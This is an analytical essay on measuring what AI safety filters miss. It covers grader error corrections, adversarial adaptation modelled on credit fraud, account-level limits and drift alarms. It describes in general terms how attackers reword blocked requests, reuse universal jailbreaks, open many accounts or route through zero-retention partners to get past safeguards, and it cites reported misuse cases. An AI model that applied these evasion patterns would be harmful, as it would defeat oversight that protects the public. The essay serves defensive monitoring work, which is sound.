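Tilting the sample too strongly toward high-scoring items makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation where 0.5% of items broke the rules, weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46% compared with weighting by views alone. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. With weights that extreme, the sample almost never includes a low-scoring violation, and when it does, that one item dominates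 the estimate. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the intervals widened by up to 63%. This is useful for a safety filter because, if the score stops working, the operator sees a wider interval rather than a falsely reassuring estimate.

Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in its example settings, and can detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%. By the paper's approximate formula, detecting a 5% change requires the equivalent of nearly 900 violating items in each day's sample. The example filter misses only 50 exchanges a day in total, so its operator can't detect changes nearly that small.

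### Letting a model do the reading

A language model can read hundreds of thousands of exchanges a day, more than people could. Dobi and colleagues report that AI labelling cut their costs more than tenfold and made daily measurement possible. But an AI grader's mistakes can easily outnumber the cases it is meant to find.

Take a grader that recognises 90% of harmful exchanges and wrongly condemns one harmless exchange in 1,000. In the random sample of 10,000, it produces about 10 false finds, against an average of half a real one. Taken at face value, its results would suggest over 1,000 misses a day. The stratified audit shows where the damage occurs:

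| Group | Real finds | False finds | Each find stands for | Imaginary misses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 18 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| All others | 0.05 | 5 | 198 | 990 |

Near the threshold, the grader's false finds barely matter. In the rest of the traffic, they are almost all it finds.

The standard remedy is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which its inventors published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The grader's finds are a mixture of correct and false ones. If r is its recall and f its false positive rate, then:

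measured share = r × true share + f × (1 − true share)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction by solving this for the true share:

true share = (measured share − f) ÷ (r − f)

With 10 finds in 10,000, the measured share is 0.1%, the same as f, so the corrected number of misses is zero. But the number of finds varies by chance, typically by about three either way. The corrected number is 445 misses a day with 14 finds and −334 with seven.

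Negative estimates are common when harm is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used an AI classifier to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, replaces them with zero. This biases an average upward. If the operator of the example filter set every negative daily estimate to zero and then averaged the days, it would report about 170 misses a day instead of 50.

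The operator also has to know f precisely. An error of 0.001 percentage points in f shifts the estimate by about 10 misses a day, and measuring f that closely would take about 10 million exchanges known to be harmless. Published corrections often rest on far fewer labels. The study of review comments estimated its classifier's false positive rate from three errors in 94 pairs. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a grader to check whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. For the film dataset MovieLens, it had only three labelled examples of one kind, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

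*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives confidence intervals for corrected estimates and a way to divide the labelling effort between the two classes so that the intervals are shorter. For a filter, almost all of that effort should go to harmless exchanges, since an error in f distorts the estimate far more than an error in r. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when r − f is small, because the formula divides by it. If the grader's recall were 20% instead of 90%, each exchange it happened to flag would move the estimate more than four times as far.

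Even a precise estimate of f may be wrong, because the formula assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate on every kind of exchange. The grader may do well on requests for recipes and badly on graduate chemistry. Dobi and colleagues therefore measure its errors on a subsample drawn in the same way as the main sample. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure, but corrects it when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured share. To stay below that limit, the example filter's grader could wrongly label no more than one in 200,000 harmless exchanges as harmful.

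Having people check what the grader finds is much simpler. In the stratified audit, that means reading about 28 exchanges, or an hour's work. This removes the false finds, to the extent that the reviewers judge correctly, and the operator only has to divide what remains by the grader's recall. The reviewers shouldn't see the grader's verdict first. The paper on recommenders reports that its labelling form displayed the verdict and so nudged people towards agreeing.

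If people check what it flags, the grader could read all 999,450 allowed exchanges. It would flag about 1,000 harmless exchanges and 45 harmful ones, which reviewers would need about 35 hours to check. In theory, this would find 90% of the misses, but the grader's recall is likely to be lower on exchanges that the filter has already missed, especially if both models were trained on similar data. Measuring that recall requires a collection of misses, which the operator lacks. Attacks that got past the filter in red-teaming are probably the best substitute.

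A grader can also fail because its scoring form has no place for the problems it detects. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human readers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The language model grader had often detected such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of those notes described trouble with order confirmations or the shopping cart. The scoring form had no category for either, so the grader filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice", and the pass-or-fail verdict did not use those scores.

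The rule of three would have put that batch's defect rate at no more than about 3%. But the rule only limits the rate at which the check would flag items, which can be lower than the true defect rate. Zhang and colleagues add that the Rogan–Gladen correction can't fix a result of zero either, because there are no flags to scale up. A safety grader whose instructions list only known kinds of weapon could fail in the same way, so it makes sense to give it a category for anything else that looks dangerous.

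### What AI companies publish

OpenAI comes closest to publishing a prevalence figure. It estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, seven times the share of messages that do, and warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improve. Reviewers auditing a sample of 10,000 users would expect to find seven such people, compared with one relevant message in a sample of 10,000 messages. Reading a user's messages from a whole week takes much longer than reading a single message, but it also gives the reviewer more evidence.

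These figures measure how common a kind of conversation is, not how many a filter missed. Anthropic regularly publishes enforcement counts. It banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About one appeal in nine succeeded, but only 3.5% of banned accounts appealed, so the error rate among all bans could be much higher or lower than that. A rise in bans could come from more misuse, better detection or a stricter policy.

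User reports are a poor guide to what a filter missed. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes combining proactive detection with user reports, but someone who has just obtained instructions for a weapon won't report the conversation, and usually nobody else has seen it. Even on Pinterest, where other users see the content, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed reports.

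Investigations reveal individual misses in detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One case began when the biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Investigators followed the account and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. In another search, the company went through 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Following leads finds far more misses per hour than reading at random, but it can't give a miss rate, because nobody knows what share of the misses connects to a lead and Anthropic writes that its published cases "aren't typical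 misuse".

The same report describes harm that a reviewer reading single exchanges would probably have missed. A company in China used Claude to run fake personas on more than 20 dating apps, which sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the apps made money. An auditor who samples exchanges at random could review dozens of these and mark every one harmless. The operator has to sample whole accounts, or groups of linked accounts, to find such cases.

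Whether a filter missed something can depend on how a miss is defined. In two other cases, researchers used Claude to design new toxins, and the biology filter let most of the work through. Anthropic says this was intended, because the filter is meant to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons, and the new compounds could also become medicines. An auditor who applied the filter's rules would count no misses, but one who judged whether the work was dangerous might count many.

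### Traffic that nobody may read

The operator can run any of these audits only if it has kept the exchanges and may read them. Many business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the AI company doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic required at least 30 days' retention by default when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. OpenAI instead began testing a system in August that looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

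Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. It now lets eligible customers use its Fable models with zero data retention for a limited time, as an interim step toward Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a product that entered public beta in November. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that the product helps detect misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, also describes it as detection that preserves zero retention.

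Automated monitoring of this kind can raise alarms, but it makes an audit harder. If the AI company's staff can't read the exchanges, they can't weed out a grader's false finds or measure its recall on that traffic. They have to use values of r and f measured on customers whose data they can read, and hope that the grader behaves the same way. A bank that worries about its own employees could have its compliance team read the flagged conversations instead, but that doesn't work when the customer itself is evading the safeguards. The platform behind the chikungunya request used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and after Anthropic banned the accounts in May, its users kept reaching Claude through partners with the same kind of agreement.

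## What changes when the people being scored try to beat the score?

An audit shows what a filter missed last month, but attackers may have changed what they send by next month. Lenders also face people who change their tactics, but banks usually leave them to fraud teams rather than scorecard teams. The fraud teams' methods suit a safety filter better than scorecard methods do.

### Four ways for the data to change

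| What changes | Lending example | Filter example |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | A lender advertises at universities, and its applicants become younger. | An AI company launches a coding tool, and twice as many exchanges contain code. |
| The base rate | A rival turns away risky borrowers, and future defaulters rise from 5% to 8% of applicants. | News of a poisoning raises harmful requests from 100 a day to 300. |
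| What a given input implies | Interest rates rise, and people who use 90% of their credit limits default more often than before. | A model becomes more capable, and its answer to the same laboratory question now gives real help with a weapon. |
| Behaviour aimed at the model | Applicants pay to have a stranger's good account appear in their credit records. | Users reword a blocked request until it gets through. |

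Statisticians call a change in who applies covariate shift, and a change in what an input implies concept drift. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) treats both as changes in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. Adversarial drift comes from behaviour aimed at the model, so unlike the other kinds, it depends on the model itself. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that this dependence is why methods for tracking ordinary drift can't solve it. Retraining a filter gives attackers a reason to try something new, whereas a lender that rebuilds its scorecard after interest rates rise doesn't make them rise again.

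Some changes also can't be detected without outcomes. A lender can see from application forms that its applicants are younger, but when heavy credit use becomes riskier, the forms look the same and only defaults reveal the change. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), only changes in the inputs can be detected without outcomes. In card fraud, outcomes arrive after days or weeks, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that fraudsters use the delay to adapt while keeping their transactions statistically similar to honest ones.

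### When is it worth changing the input?

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes scoring as a game with two moves. The lender or operator publishes a classifier, then each person may alter their input, at a cost, before it is scored. Acceptance is worth 1 to the person and rejection −1, so crossing the threshold gains them 2. People who would already be accepted change nothing. Anyone else makes the lowest-cost change that would get them accepted, but only if it costs less than 2.

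We can apply this rule to the example filter with a Gini of 0.98. Its threshold t is 3.29 standard deviations above the harmless mean, where it flags half of the harmful exchanges. Suppose that lowering a score by one standard deviation costs an attacker c, and that getting the answer is worth g. The attacker can then afford to lower the score by up to m = g ÷ c. Every harmful exchange that would have scored between t and t + m now scores just below t, so the filter catches only those that started above t + m:

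recall = Φ(d′ − t − m)

The operator could restore the old recall by lowering the threshold by m. The table shows what that would cost:

| m | Recall at the old threshold | Harmless flags a day if the operator restores 50% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 2,600 |
| 1 | 16% | 11,000 |
| 2 | 2% | 98,000 |

In lending, the same correction can do the lender almost no harm. Good applicants want the loan as much as bad ones do, so if all of them can raise their scores by the same amount equally easily, the lender can raise its cut-off by that amount and accept exactly the people it accepted before. Good applicants near the cut-off are worse off, because they now have to inflate their scores too. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books at home, where parents can buy an attic full of them. Harmless users of an AI model mostly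 don't know that a filter is scoring them, so they don't adjust, and a lower threshold blocks more of them.

The calculation assumes that attackers know their scores and stop as soon as they are under the threshold. With m at 1, 34 of the day's 100 harmful exchanges would score just below the threshold, where an audit of high-scoring exchanges could find them. Secrecy helps because attackers who can't see their scores have to guess or experiment. But Hardt and colleagues don't consider it a robust defence, since details leak and outsiders can often learn how a classifier works from its decisions.

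Dalvi and colleagues tested how adaptation affects a spam filter, using a mailing list with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. It missed all 481 when simulated spammers could add words, losing 1 point for each added word and gaining 20 for each message that got through. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) repeated an experiment by Hardt and colleagues and reported that adaptation cut an unprepared model's accuracy from 81% to about 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

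A filter built to account for the spammers' changes missed only 93 messages and wrongly blocked no legitimate ones. For each message, it estimated how likely a spammer was to have produced it by disguising ordinary spam, and counted that as evidence of spam. This result is optimistic because the filter was given the spammers' costs and methods, while the spammers assumed they faced the ordinary filter.

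When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammers and the filter keep adapting to each other, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Words that spammers added soon became signs of spam, so the spammers dropped them. The retrained filter then stopped counting those words as signs of spam, and the spammers went back to them. An operator that retrains only on recent attacks could fall into this cycle, so it should keep old attacks in its training data.

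An operator could in principle calculate its best classifier from the attackers' costs, but a filter's operator seldom knows them. Even with known costs, the calculation can be hard. Hardt and colleagues do it efficiently for simple costs, such as the price of extra books, but prove that for general costs even a close approximation is NP-hard, so a fast method is unlikely to exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a related hardness result for classifiers that are only locally optimal.

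Dalvi and colleagues point out that a spammer won't alter a message so much that it no longer sells the product. Attackers on AI models face a similar limit, because disguising a request can make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% correctly, but only 32% under one type of attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that do less damage to the answer.

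### Credit has adversaries too

Some people apply for loans with stolen identities or false details and never intend to repay. Others behave well at first. OCC's *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook from the US regulator of national banks, describes criminals who combine a real Social Security number with invented details to create a person who doesn't exist. They apply for cards until a lender grants a small limit, then spend and repay reliably. The invented person's credit score rises, lenders offer more credit, and eventually the criminals spend up to the limit on every card and stop paying. The industry calls this a "bust out".

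A scorecard is poorly suited to catching this scheme, because the criminals spend months producing the behaviour that the scorecard rewards. The OCC says that the usual fraud checks also generally fail, and that banks often discover the scheme only when they try to collect the debt. A safety filter would have the same weakness if its operator relaxed the threshold for accounts with a long, clean history.

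People can also buy a better credit history. American credit records include accounts on which someone is an "authorised user", meaning that they may use another person's card without owing the debt. In 2007, companies began selling places on strangers' accounts. The buyer received no card or account number, but the account's whole history appeared in the buyer's record. Lenders couldn't ignore all authorised-user accounts, because US rules required them to consider those shared with a spouse, and the records didn't show which ones those were.

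In *Credit Where None is Due?*, Federal Reserve researchers Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) estimated how much people could raise their credit scores by buying a place on someone else's account. They used 232,467 real credit records and a scoring model that ranked people from 0 to 100. To each record they added an account opened 16 years earlier, with a $15,000 limit, almost no debt and no late payments. Scores rose by 6.9 points on average, but people with no more than two accounts of their own went from 44.6 to 64.0. More than a quarter of the 56,000 subprime borrowers moved up to near-prime, but only 7.9% of those with two or more recent delinquencies did. These figures are close to the most a buyer could gain, and they don't measure how many people bought places.

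The company behind the FICO score responded by giving authorised-user accounts less weight. This probably reduced the score's accuracy only slightly. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without these accounts, its KS statistic fell only from 57.1 to 57.0 on a scale of 100. Filter builders can test each input the same way, by asking how easily an attacker could change it and how much accuracy the filter would lose without it. Scoring the whole exchange makes sense because it is harder to change the content of a useful answer without making it less useful than to reword a prompt.

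### How card-fraud teams work

Most large card issuers have dedicated fraud staff, according to the OCC. They have to work quickly because the vast majority of fraud losses occur on or before the day the bank blocks the account. A scorecard that a lender rebuilds after a year of outcomes would be far too slow.

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) describe a system based on the one their industrial partner uses. Fixed rules deny payments that are clearly fraudulent. A classifier scores the rest, and the riskiest go to investigators, who phone the cardholders. When investigators confirm a fraud, they block the card and check its other recent payments. The bank retrains the classifier at the end of each day. The bank also learns from disputed payments, and assumes that payments were genuine if cardholders do not dispute them within a set period, such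 as a month.

The researchers tested several ways of training the classifier on 54.8 million online payments from 2014 and 2015, of which 0.24% were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after 15 days.

| How the classifier learned | Share of checked cards that were fraudulent |
|---|---|
| Once, with no updates | 23% |
| Daily, from labels at least 15 days old | 24% |
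| Daily, from old labels and investigators' recent findings, mixed together | 25% |
| Daily, with a separate model for the investigators' findings and the two scores averaged | 38% |

Daily retraining on old labels barely helped here, although it raised the share from 20% to 24% in a smaller dataset from 2013. The investigators' findings were much more useful, but only when a separate model was trained on them. When the two were combined, the old labels outweighed the findings because there were far more of them.

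The findings are also a biased sample, because investigators check only the cards that the classifier ranks as riskiest. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this problem from simple delay. Late labels make a performance estimate out of date but don't bias it, provided that neither the model's decisions nor the outcomes affect which labels arrive or when. In card fraud, both do. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried to correct the bias by reweighting, much as lenders do with rejected applicants, and again it did harm. In a related test on the model trained only on investigators' findings, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell from 32% to 26%. The correction gave the least weight to the riskiest payments, because they were the most likely to be checked, although they were the most important for the model to learn from.

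A filter's operator could copy much of this arrangement, including the queue, the frequent retraining and the separate model for recent findings, but would struggle to get comparable labels. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) explains that banks eventually learn about the fraud they missed, whereas a filter's operator has to rely on random audits.

Unlike fraud teams, a filter's operator can also train it against an attack method without waiting for many real cases, provided that someone has discovered the method. Sharma and colleagues generate new training attacks by prompting a model with descriptions of known methods, and they can cover a new kind of harm by updating their filter's constitution.

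Fraud teams also look for links. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues mention research that found useful signals in the network connecting cardholders and shops. If many stolen cards were used at one shop, for instance, its other customers may be at risk. A filter's operator can similarly look for accounts that share a payment method or send nearly identical requests. The team's capacity also matters, because the queue has to be shorter when fewer reviewers are available. *FraudFox* (2026) describes a fraud system, now used in online retail, that was designed to cope with both adapting fraudsters and changes in the number of investigators.

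### Counting people instead of exchanges

A fraudulent payment often looks ordinary until someone compares it with the customer's earlier ones. Tan and colleagues tested language models on 16,140 transactions from a financial platform, 813 of them fraudulent. Given only the current transaction, Claude Opus 4.5 blocked 9.7% of all transactions. Given the user's recent history as well, it blocked 5.1%, but the share of fraud it caught rose by 5.6 percentage points.

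Credit models often measure outcomes by person, too. In the model that Avery and colleagues used, a borrower counted as bad if any one of their accounts fell 90 days behind within 18 months. A safety filter's recall usually counts exchanges instead, which can make the filter look much stronger than it is against a determined person.

Suppose a filter stops 99% of a person's attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. Someone who makes 500 attempts will succeed at least once with probability:

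1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3%

Now suppose the operator closes the account at the tenth flag. The person fails completely only if the filter flags the first ten attempts in a row, so the chance of at least one success falls to:

1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%

The filter is exactly as accurate as before, so the improvement comes from limiting the number of attempts, and it disappears if the person can keep opening accounts. With 10 accounts, the chance of success rises to 63%, and with 50 it is back at 99.3%. On average, the person would need between 10 and 11 accounts to succeed once. At $20 per account, that is about $210, which may put off a curious teenager but not someone planning an attack. Identity checks and links between accounts help by making each new account more expensive. If the operator recognises all of a person's accounts and counts the flags together, the chance of success returns to 9.6%.

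Shared methods are more serious because they break the assumption that attempts are independent. A filter that stops 99% of attempts may stop most methods every time and one method almost never. Someone could then repeat a failing method 500 times and fail every time, while anyone who has learned the working method will probably succeed on the first try. If a method works 80% of the time, the chance that its user collects ten flags before the first success is 0.2^10, or about one in 10 million, so the ten-flag rule offers almost no protection.

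The number of answers the person needs also matters. Red-teamers testing the filter of Cunningham and colleagues had to get answers to eight questions. If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, someone who needs eight successes has only about a 13% chance of getting them in 500 attempts, even if the operator never closes the account. A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle too, because the same method works for nearly every question. Account limits therefore protect well against persistence and luck, but once a reusable method is circulating, the operator has to find it and retrain the filter.

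Closing accounts also affects harmless users. A user whose harmless exchanges are flagged 0.05% of the time will almost never reach ten flags in 1,000 exchanges. But a toxicologist whose questions trigger the filter 5% of the time has a better than even chance of reaching ten within 200. Several flags on one account are strong evidence only if they are independent. If one account in 10,000 belonged to an attacker, two independent flags from the earlier example filter would raise the odds that an account was an attacker's to about 100 to 1. The toxicologist's flags all have the same innocent cause, so the tenth adds very little evidence to the first. A reviewer should look at such an account before the operator closes it.

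Lenders use behavioural scoring to regularly rescore existing customers from how they use their accounts, and can lower a customer's credit limit without closing the account. A filter's operator could similarly combine an account's recent flags, near misses and links to closed accounts into one score. As that score rises, the operator could lower the filter's threshold for the account, ask for proof of identity, or send the account to a reviewer. In a bust-out scheme, a borrower builds a good history before running up debt they don't intend to repay, which suggests that a clean history should count for less in this score than recent signs of trouble.

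Business accounts need different limits. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, a company that sends 100,000 of them a day through one account would get about 50 false flags a day, and a ten-flag rule would close the account within five hours. The operator can instead compare the account's flag rate with its own past rate, as fraud teams compare a payment with the cardholder's habits. Even then, one attacker among the company's thousands of users would barely change the account's rate, so the operator needs the company to send a separate identifier for each user.

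## Can a population stability index detect an attack?

Filter operators want to detect an attack on the day it starts. For early warning, lenders use the population stability index (PSI), which compares today's scores with scores from when the scorecard was developed. The PSI doesn't work as an attack alarm for a filter, because even a large attack changes only a tiny share of the traffic. It catches some faults in the filter itself, but flag counts and replayed test cases are better at this.

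### How lenders use the index

A lender divides the score range into bands, typically ten that each held 10% of applicants at development. If q is a band's share at development and P is its share today, then:

PSI = sum over all bands of (P − q) × ln(P ÷ q)

A band adds nothing to the PSI if its share hasn't changed, and a positive amount if its share has grown or shrunk. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) gives an example in which one band falls from 10% to 5% of applicants and another rises from 10% to 15%. The shrinking band adds 0.035 and the growing one 0.020, so the PSI is 0.055.

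*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual PSI limits to a 1994 book by E. M. Lewis. The lender does nothing if the PSI is below 0.1, investigates if it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and considers rebuilding the scorecard if it is above 0.25. A high PSI can also lead to a Federal Reserve audit, according to Yurdakul's *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018), yet banks use these limits without reference to how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.

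### What the limits leave out

The shares in the bands vary by chance even when the population is stable, and they vary more in small samples. If nothing has changed, PSI multiplied by the number of cases approximately follows a chi-square distribution, a standard curve for sums of squared chance variations. Its shape depends on the number of bands minus one. With ten bands, the product averages 9 and exceeds 16.92 only 5% of the time, so dividing 16.92 by the number of cases gives a limit with a 5% false alarm rate:

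| Cases | PSI that chance alone exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000017 |

These figures treat the development shares as exact. If they come from a sample of the same size as today's, the limits double.

Lewis's limits are the same for every sample size. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 borrowers with no real change, PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples with ten bands and 2% with five. For large samples, the limits are too lenient. Du Pisanie and Visagie ran a million simulations at each of several sample sizes from 1,000 to 1,000,000, again with no real change, and PSI never reached even 0.1.

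PSI also depends on the choice of bands. If ten bands each held 10% of applicants at development and now alternate between 5% and 15%, PSI is 0.275, high enough to consider rebuilding the scorecard. Merging neighbouring bands into pairs gives five bands of 20%, the same as at development, so PSI drops to zero.

PSI becomes infinite when a band is empty in one period but not the other. This happened when Du Pisanie and colleagues simulated two sets of 10,000 customers whose outstanding balances followed the same distribution. The band for very large balances happened to be empty in the first set but contained a few people in the second. An operator could avoid this by adding half an exchange to every band's count, but might then overlook a real change. If 100 exchanges a day began to land in a band that was empty at development, a filter with a million daily exchanges would have a PSI of only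 about 0.0005.

### Four changes in the example filter's traffic

Suppose the example filter's score range has ten bands, each containing 100,000 of the million daily exchanges. Harmful requests double from 100 a day to 200, and the extra 100 all land in one band. That band's share rises from 10% to 10.009%, and PSI is about 0.0000001, a millionth of the lower limit of 0.1. Harmful requests would have to rise to about 143,000 a day for PSI to reach that limit this way.

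The operator can make the index more sensitive by giving flagged exchanges their own band, which holds 0.05% of traffic, or 500 exchanges. If all 100 extra requests land there, PSI is about 0.00002, which is still thousands of times too low for an alarm. The formula gives very little weight to a band with so little traffic. The filter would have to flag about 26,000 exchanges a day for PSI to reach 0.1.

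A plain count of flags works far better. It rises from 500 to 600, and if flags arrive independently, the daily count normally has a standard deviation of √500, or about 22. The increase is therefore 4.5 standard deviations, which chance alone would produce less than once in a century.

Now suppose that nobody attacks, but the company launches a homework helper for children. The helper's exchanges all get similar scores, so one of the ten score bands grows from 10% to 30% of traffic while the others shrink in proportion. The PSI is 0.27. Under the lenders' rule, the operator should consider rebuilding the filter, even though it works as well as before.

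The most worrying change is a new jailbreak that makes harmful exchanges score low. If 100 new attackers use it, PSI stays close to zero and the number of flags stays at 500. If the existing attackers adopt it as well, the filter no longer flags the 90 harmful exchanges it used to catch, and the count falls to 410, a drop of four standard deviations. The operator could easily mistake this for good news, so they should set an alarm for unusual falls as well as rises.

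### Would a stricter test help?

The operator could replace Lewis's limits with the statistical limit, which is 0.000017 for a million exchanges. But small, harmless changes would constantly set off the alarm. If a public holiday moved one band from 10% to 10.2% of traffic, PSI would be 0.000044, more than twice the limit. Doubling the harmful traffic in one of the ten bands would still produce a PSI far below the limit.

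The KS drift test has the same weakness. It compares the share of cases below each score at development with the share today, and takes the largest gap. Du Pisanie and colleagues applied it to a sample of 100,000 customers in which the share of men had risen from 50% to 50.5%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large only 0.15% of the time (the p-value), so the test rejected stability. Most lenders would ignore such a small change. In a sample of a million, a rise to 50.16% would be enough for the test to reject stability.

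An attack shifts the scores even less. With a million exchanges, the KS drift test raises an alarm at the 5% level when the gap reaches about 0.14 percentage points. An extra 100 harmful exchanges can widen the gap by at most 0.01 points, even if the filter flags all of them, so the test would detect the holiday but not a doubling of attacks.

This problem isn't specific to lending. *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared American cancer data from different years. Chi-square tests found statistically significant but small differences in most comparisons. PSI's fixed limits help someone who wants to ignore minor changes in a huge dataset, but they don't help an operator for whom minor changes matter most.

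Potgieter and colleagues propose a test of whether the population has changed by more than a stated amount that the lender can accept, rather than whether it has changed at all. They tried it on several real portfolios. In one sample of 10,000 borrowers, two of the twenty risk bands had shrunk from 500 people each to 150 and 170, but PSI was only 0.106, barely enough to prompt an investigation. Under the new test, the change was large enough to require rebuilding the scorecard. In another sample, the KS drift test flagged small differences that were within the new test's tolerance.

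However, their recommended tolerance shrinks as the sample grows. With their settings, the tolerance for the example filter would be about 210 exchanges per band, and ordinary daily variation would regularly exceed it. If the operator instead set a tolerance of one percentage point, or 10,000 exchanges per band, the test would miss a hundredfold increase in attacks. No tolerance solves this, because ordinary users change the score distribution much more than attackers do.

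Du Pisanie and colleagues review several other measures. The table compares three of them with PSI for the extra 100 flagged attacks and for the homework helper.

| Measure | Calculation | Suggested limit | 100 extra flagged attacks | Homework helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | See the formula above | 0.1 and 0.25 | 0.00002 | 0.27 |
| Largest relative change | The largest change in any band, divided by q | 0.2 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
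| Effect size | Each band's change divided by √(q(1 − q)), averaged with weights q | 0.1 | 0.00004 | 0.13 |
| Overlap | The sum of the smaller of P and q in each band | None | 99.99% | 80% |

Only the largest relative change responds to the attack. Lenders may find it too sensitive to changes in small bands. In one simulation, incomes counted as unstable under this measure because one band had grown by chance from about 3% to 3.7% of customers. This sensitivity is useful for a filter because the flagged band is by far the smallest, but the measure also responds strongly to the homework helper. An operator who applied it to the flagged band alone would be tracking the percentage change in the flag rate.

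The review also covers the population accuracy index, which compares the uncertainty of the model's average predictions now and at development. This index can miss a complete shift in the population. If three customers had values of −2, 1 and 1 at development and three new ones have 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, the index indicates no substantial change, even though the two groups don't overlap at all.

None of these measures shows how much a change affects defaults. Du Pisanie and colleagues simulated a population in which six attributes shifted by five percentage points. The average chance of default rose from 9.92% to 10.67%, but PSI stayed below 0.025 for all six attributes.

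### Recent evidence on drift alarms

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a workshop paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR, measures how often five drift detectors raise false alarms when they run continuously. PSI gave frequent false alarms in small batches but became much steadier above about 200 cases. This fits the chi-square approximation, under which a ten-band PSI exceeds 0.1 by chance about 35% of the time with 100 cases and 2% of the time with 200. The KS drift test and two other statistical detectors were more reliable than PSI in small batches, but their false alarm rates kept fluctuating as batches grew.

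Small false alarm rates add up when an operator runs many tests. With 20 daily tests at a 1% false alarm rate each, the operator should expect one false alarm every five days. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed rate by the number of tests, so each test's rate would be 0.05%. A count would then have to move 3.5 standard deviations to raise an alarm, instead of 2.6. In the workshop paper, this correction reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss more real changes.

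Another study suggests that a filter can stop working while its scores still look fairly normal. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They then added random noise to the embeddings to imitate an update to the language model. The classifier's AUC fell from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing, but its average confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73. It had a confidence above 80% in 72% of its wrong predictions. An operator who tracked only average confidence could easily have missed the failure.

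The shifts were artificial, though, and Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently. The shifts were also larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues equate noise of 0.02 with a turn of about 1° in the embedding's direction, but their formula adds noise of that size to each of the embedding's 896 numbers, which turns it by about 31°. The study therefore shows that confidence is a poor warning sign, but it doesn't show that a typical update would destroy a filter.

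The worst of Shire and Kim's real model updates raised the share of harmless prompts above the threshold from 1% to 15%. A PSI with two bands, one on each side of the threshold, would have been 0.40, well above the upper limit. But if the share had only doubled from 1% to 2%, the PSI would have been 0.007, and the operator would have had no warning from the index that twice as many users with harmless prompts were losing their answers.

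### What stability checks do catch

PSI is useful for detecting faults that affect a large share of traffic. Suppose a software error makes a quarter of exchanges reach the filter as empty text, which leaves them unprotected, and all of these score in the lowest band. PSI would be 0.33, and the operator would get an alarm within a day without labelling any exchanges.

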